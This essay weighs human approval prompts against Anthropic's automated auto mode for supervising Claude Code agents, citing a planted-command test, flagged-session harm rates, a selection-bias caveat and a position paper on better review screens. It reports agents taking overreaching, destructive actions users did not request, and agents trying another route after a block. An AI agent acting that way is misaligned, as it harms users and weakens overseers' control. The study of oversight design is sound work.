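In Yan's experiment, some people had an AI model approve some of the necessary actions for them and decided on the rest themselves. They spent an average of 120 seconds supervising, compared with 142 for people who reviewed everything. But they did not block more of the actions that overreached, perhaps because nothing in their prompts indicated that software had singled out those actions for review.

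Anthropic's *auto mode* checks actions automatically and blocks some of them, instead of passing them all to the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's plans on 14 August 2026. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

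The best argument for replacing approval prompts with software comes from Anthropic's test, in which the software stopped 937 of 1,053 planted commands, far more than people did. People caught only six that the software missed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to 943. If the testers behaved like ordinary users, the prompts added almost no protection beyond the software's. Replacing them also lets people concentrate on decisions they do examine, such as whether to accept a plan.

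Mitchell and colleagues respond that people need better support for their judgement. They accept automated checks as a supplement, for properties that don't require judgement. Software can detect that a command deletes a database, but it may not be able to determine whether the user wants that. Their best argument is that a person who has stopped following the agent's work will be least prepared when the software does leave a decision to her. They suggest letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then showing all the changes together, or offering several actions to choose from instead of one to accept or reject.

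Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test these designs on agents. Some of their other proposals, such as rotating supervisors and scheduling breaks, suit a workplace better than a household. But Anthropic's test doesn't refute their argument, because it compared the software with the ordinary prompts that they also criticise. The more informative screens that Hossain and colleagues tested might have compared more favourably with the software.

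Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

Users chose their own settings, so this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those who follow that advice will use manual approval for the most dangerous work. This could make manual approval look worse even if it prevented some harm. More cautious or experienced people may also prefer one of the settings.

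Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two settings look very different when serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, six of which end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6% and 2.4%.

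A controlled trial would randomly assign people to a setting and count harm across all their sessions. It could include a third group with the more informative approval screens, to test Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. For consumer agents, the trial would also need to include deliberately planted purchase errors, because software that reliably blocks destructive commands may still allow a valid payment for a flight on the wrong day.
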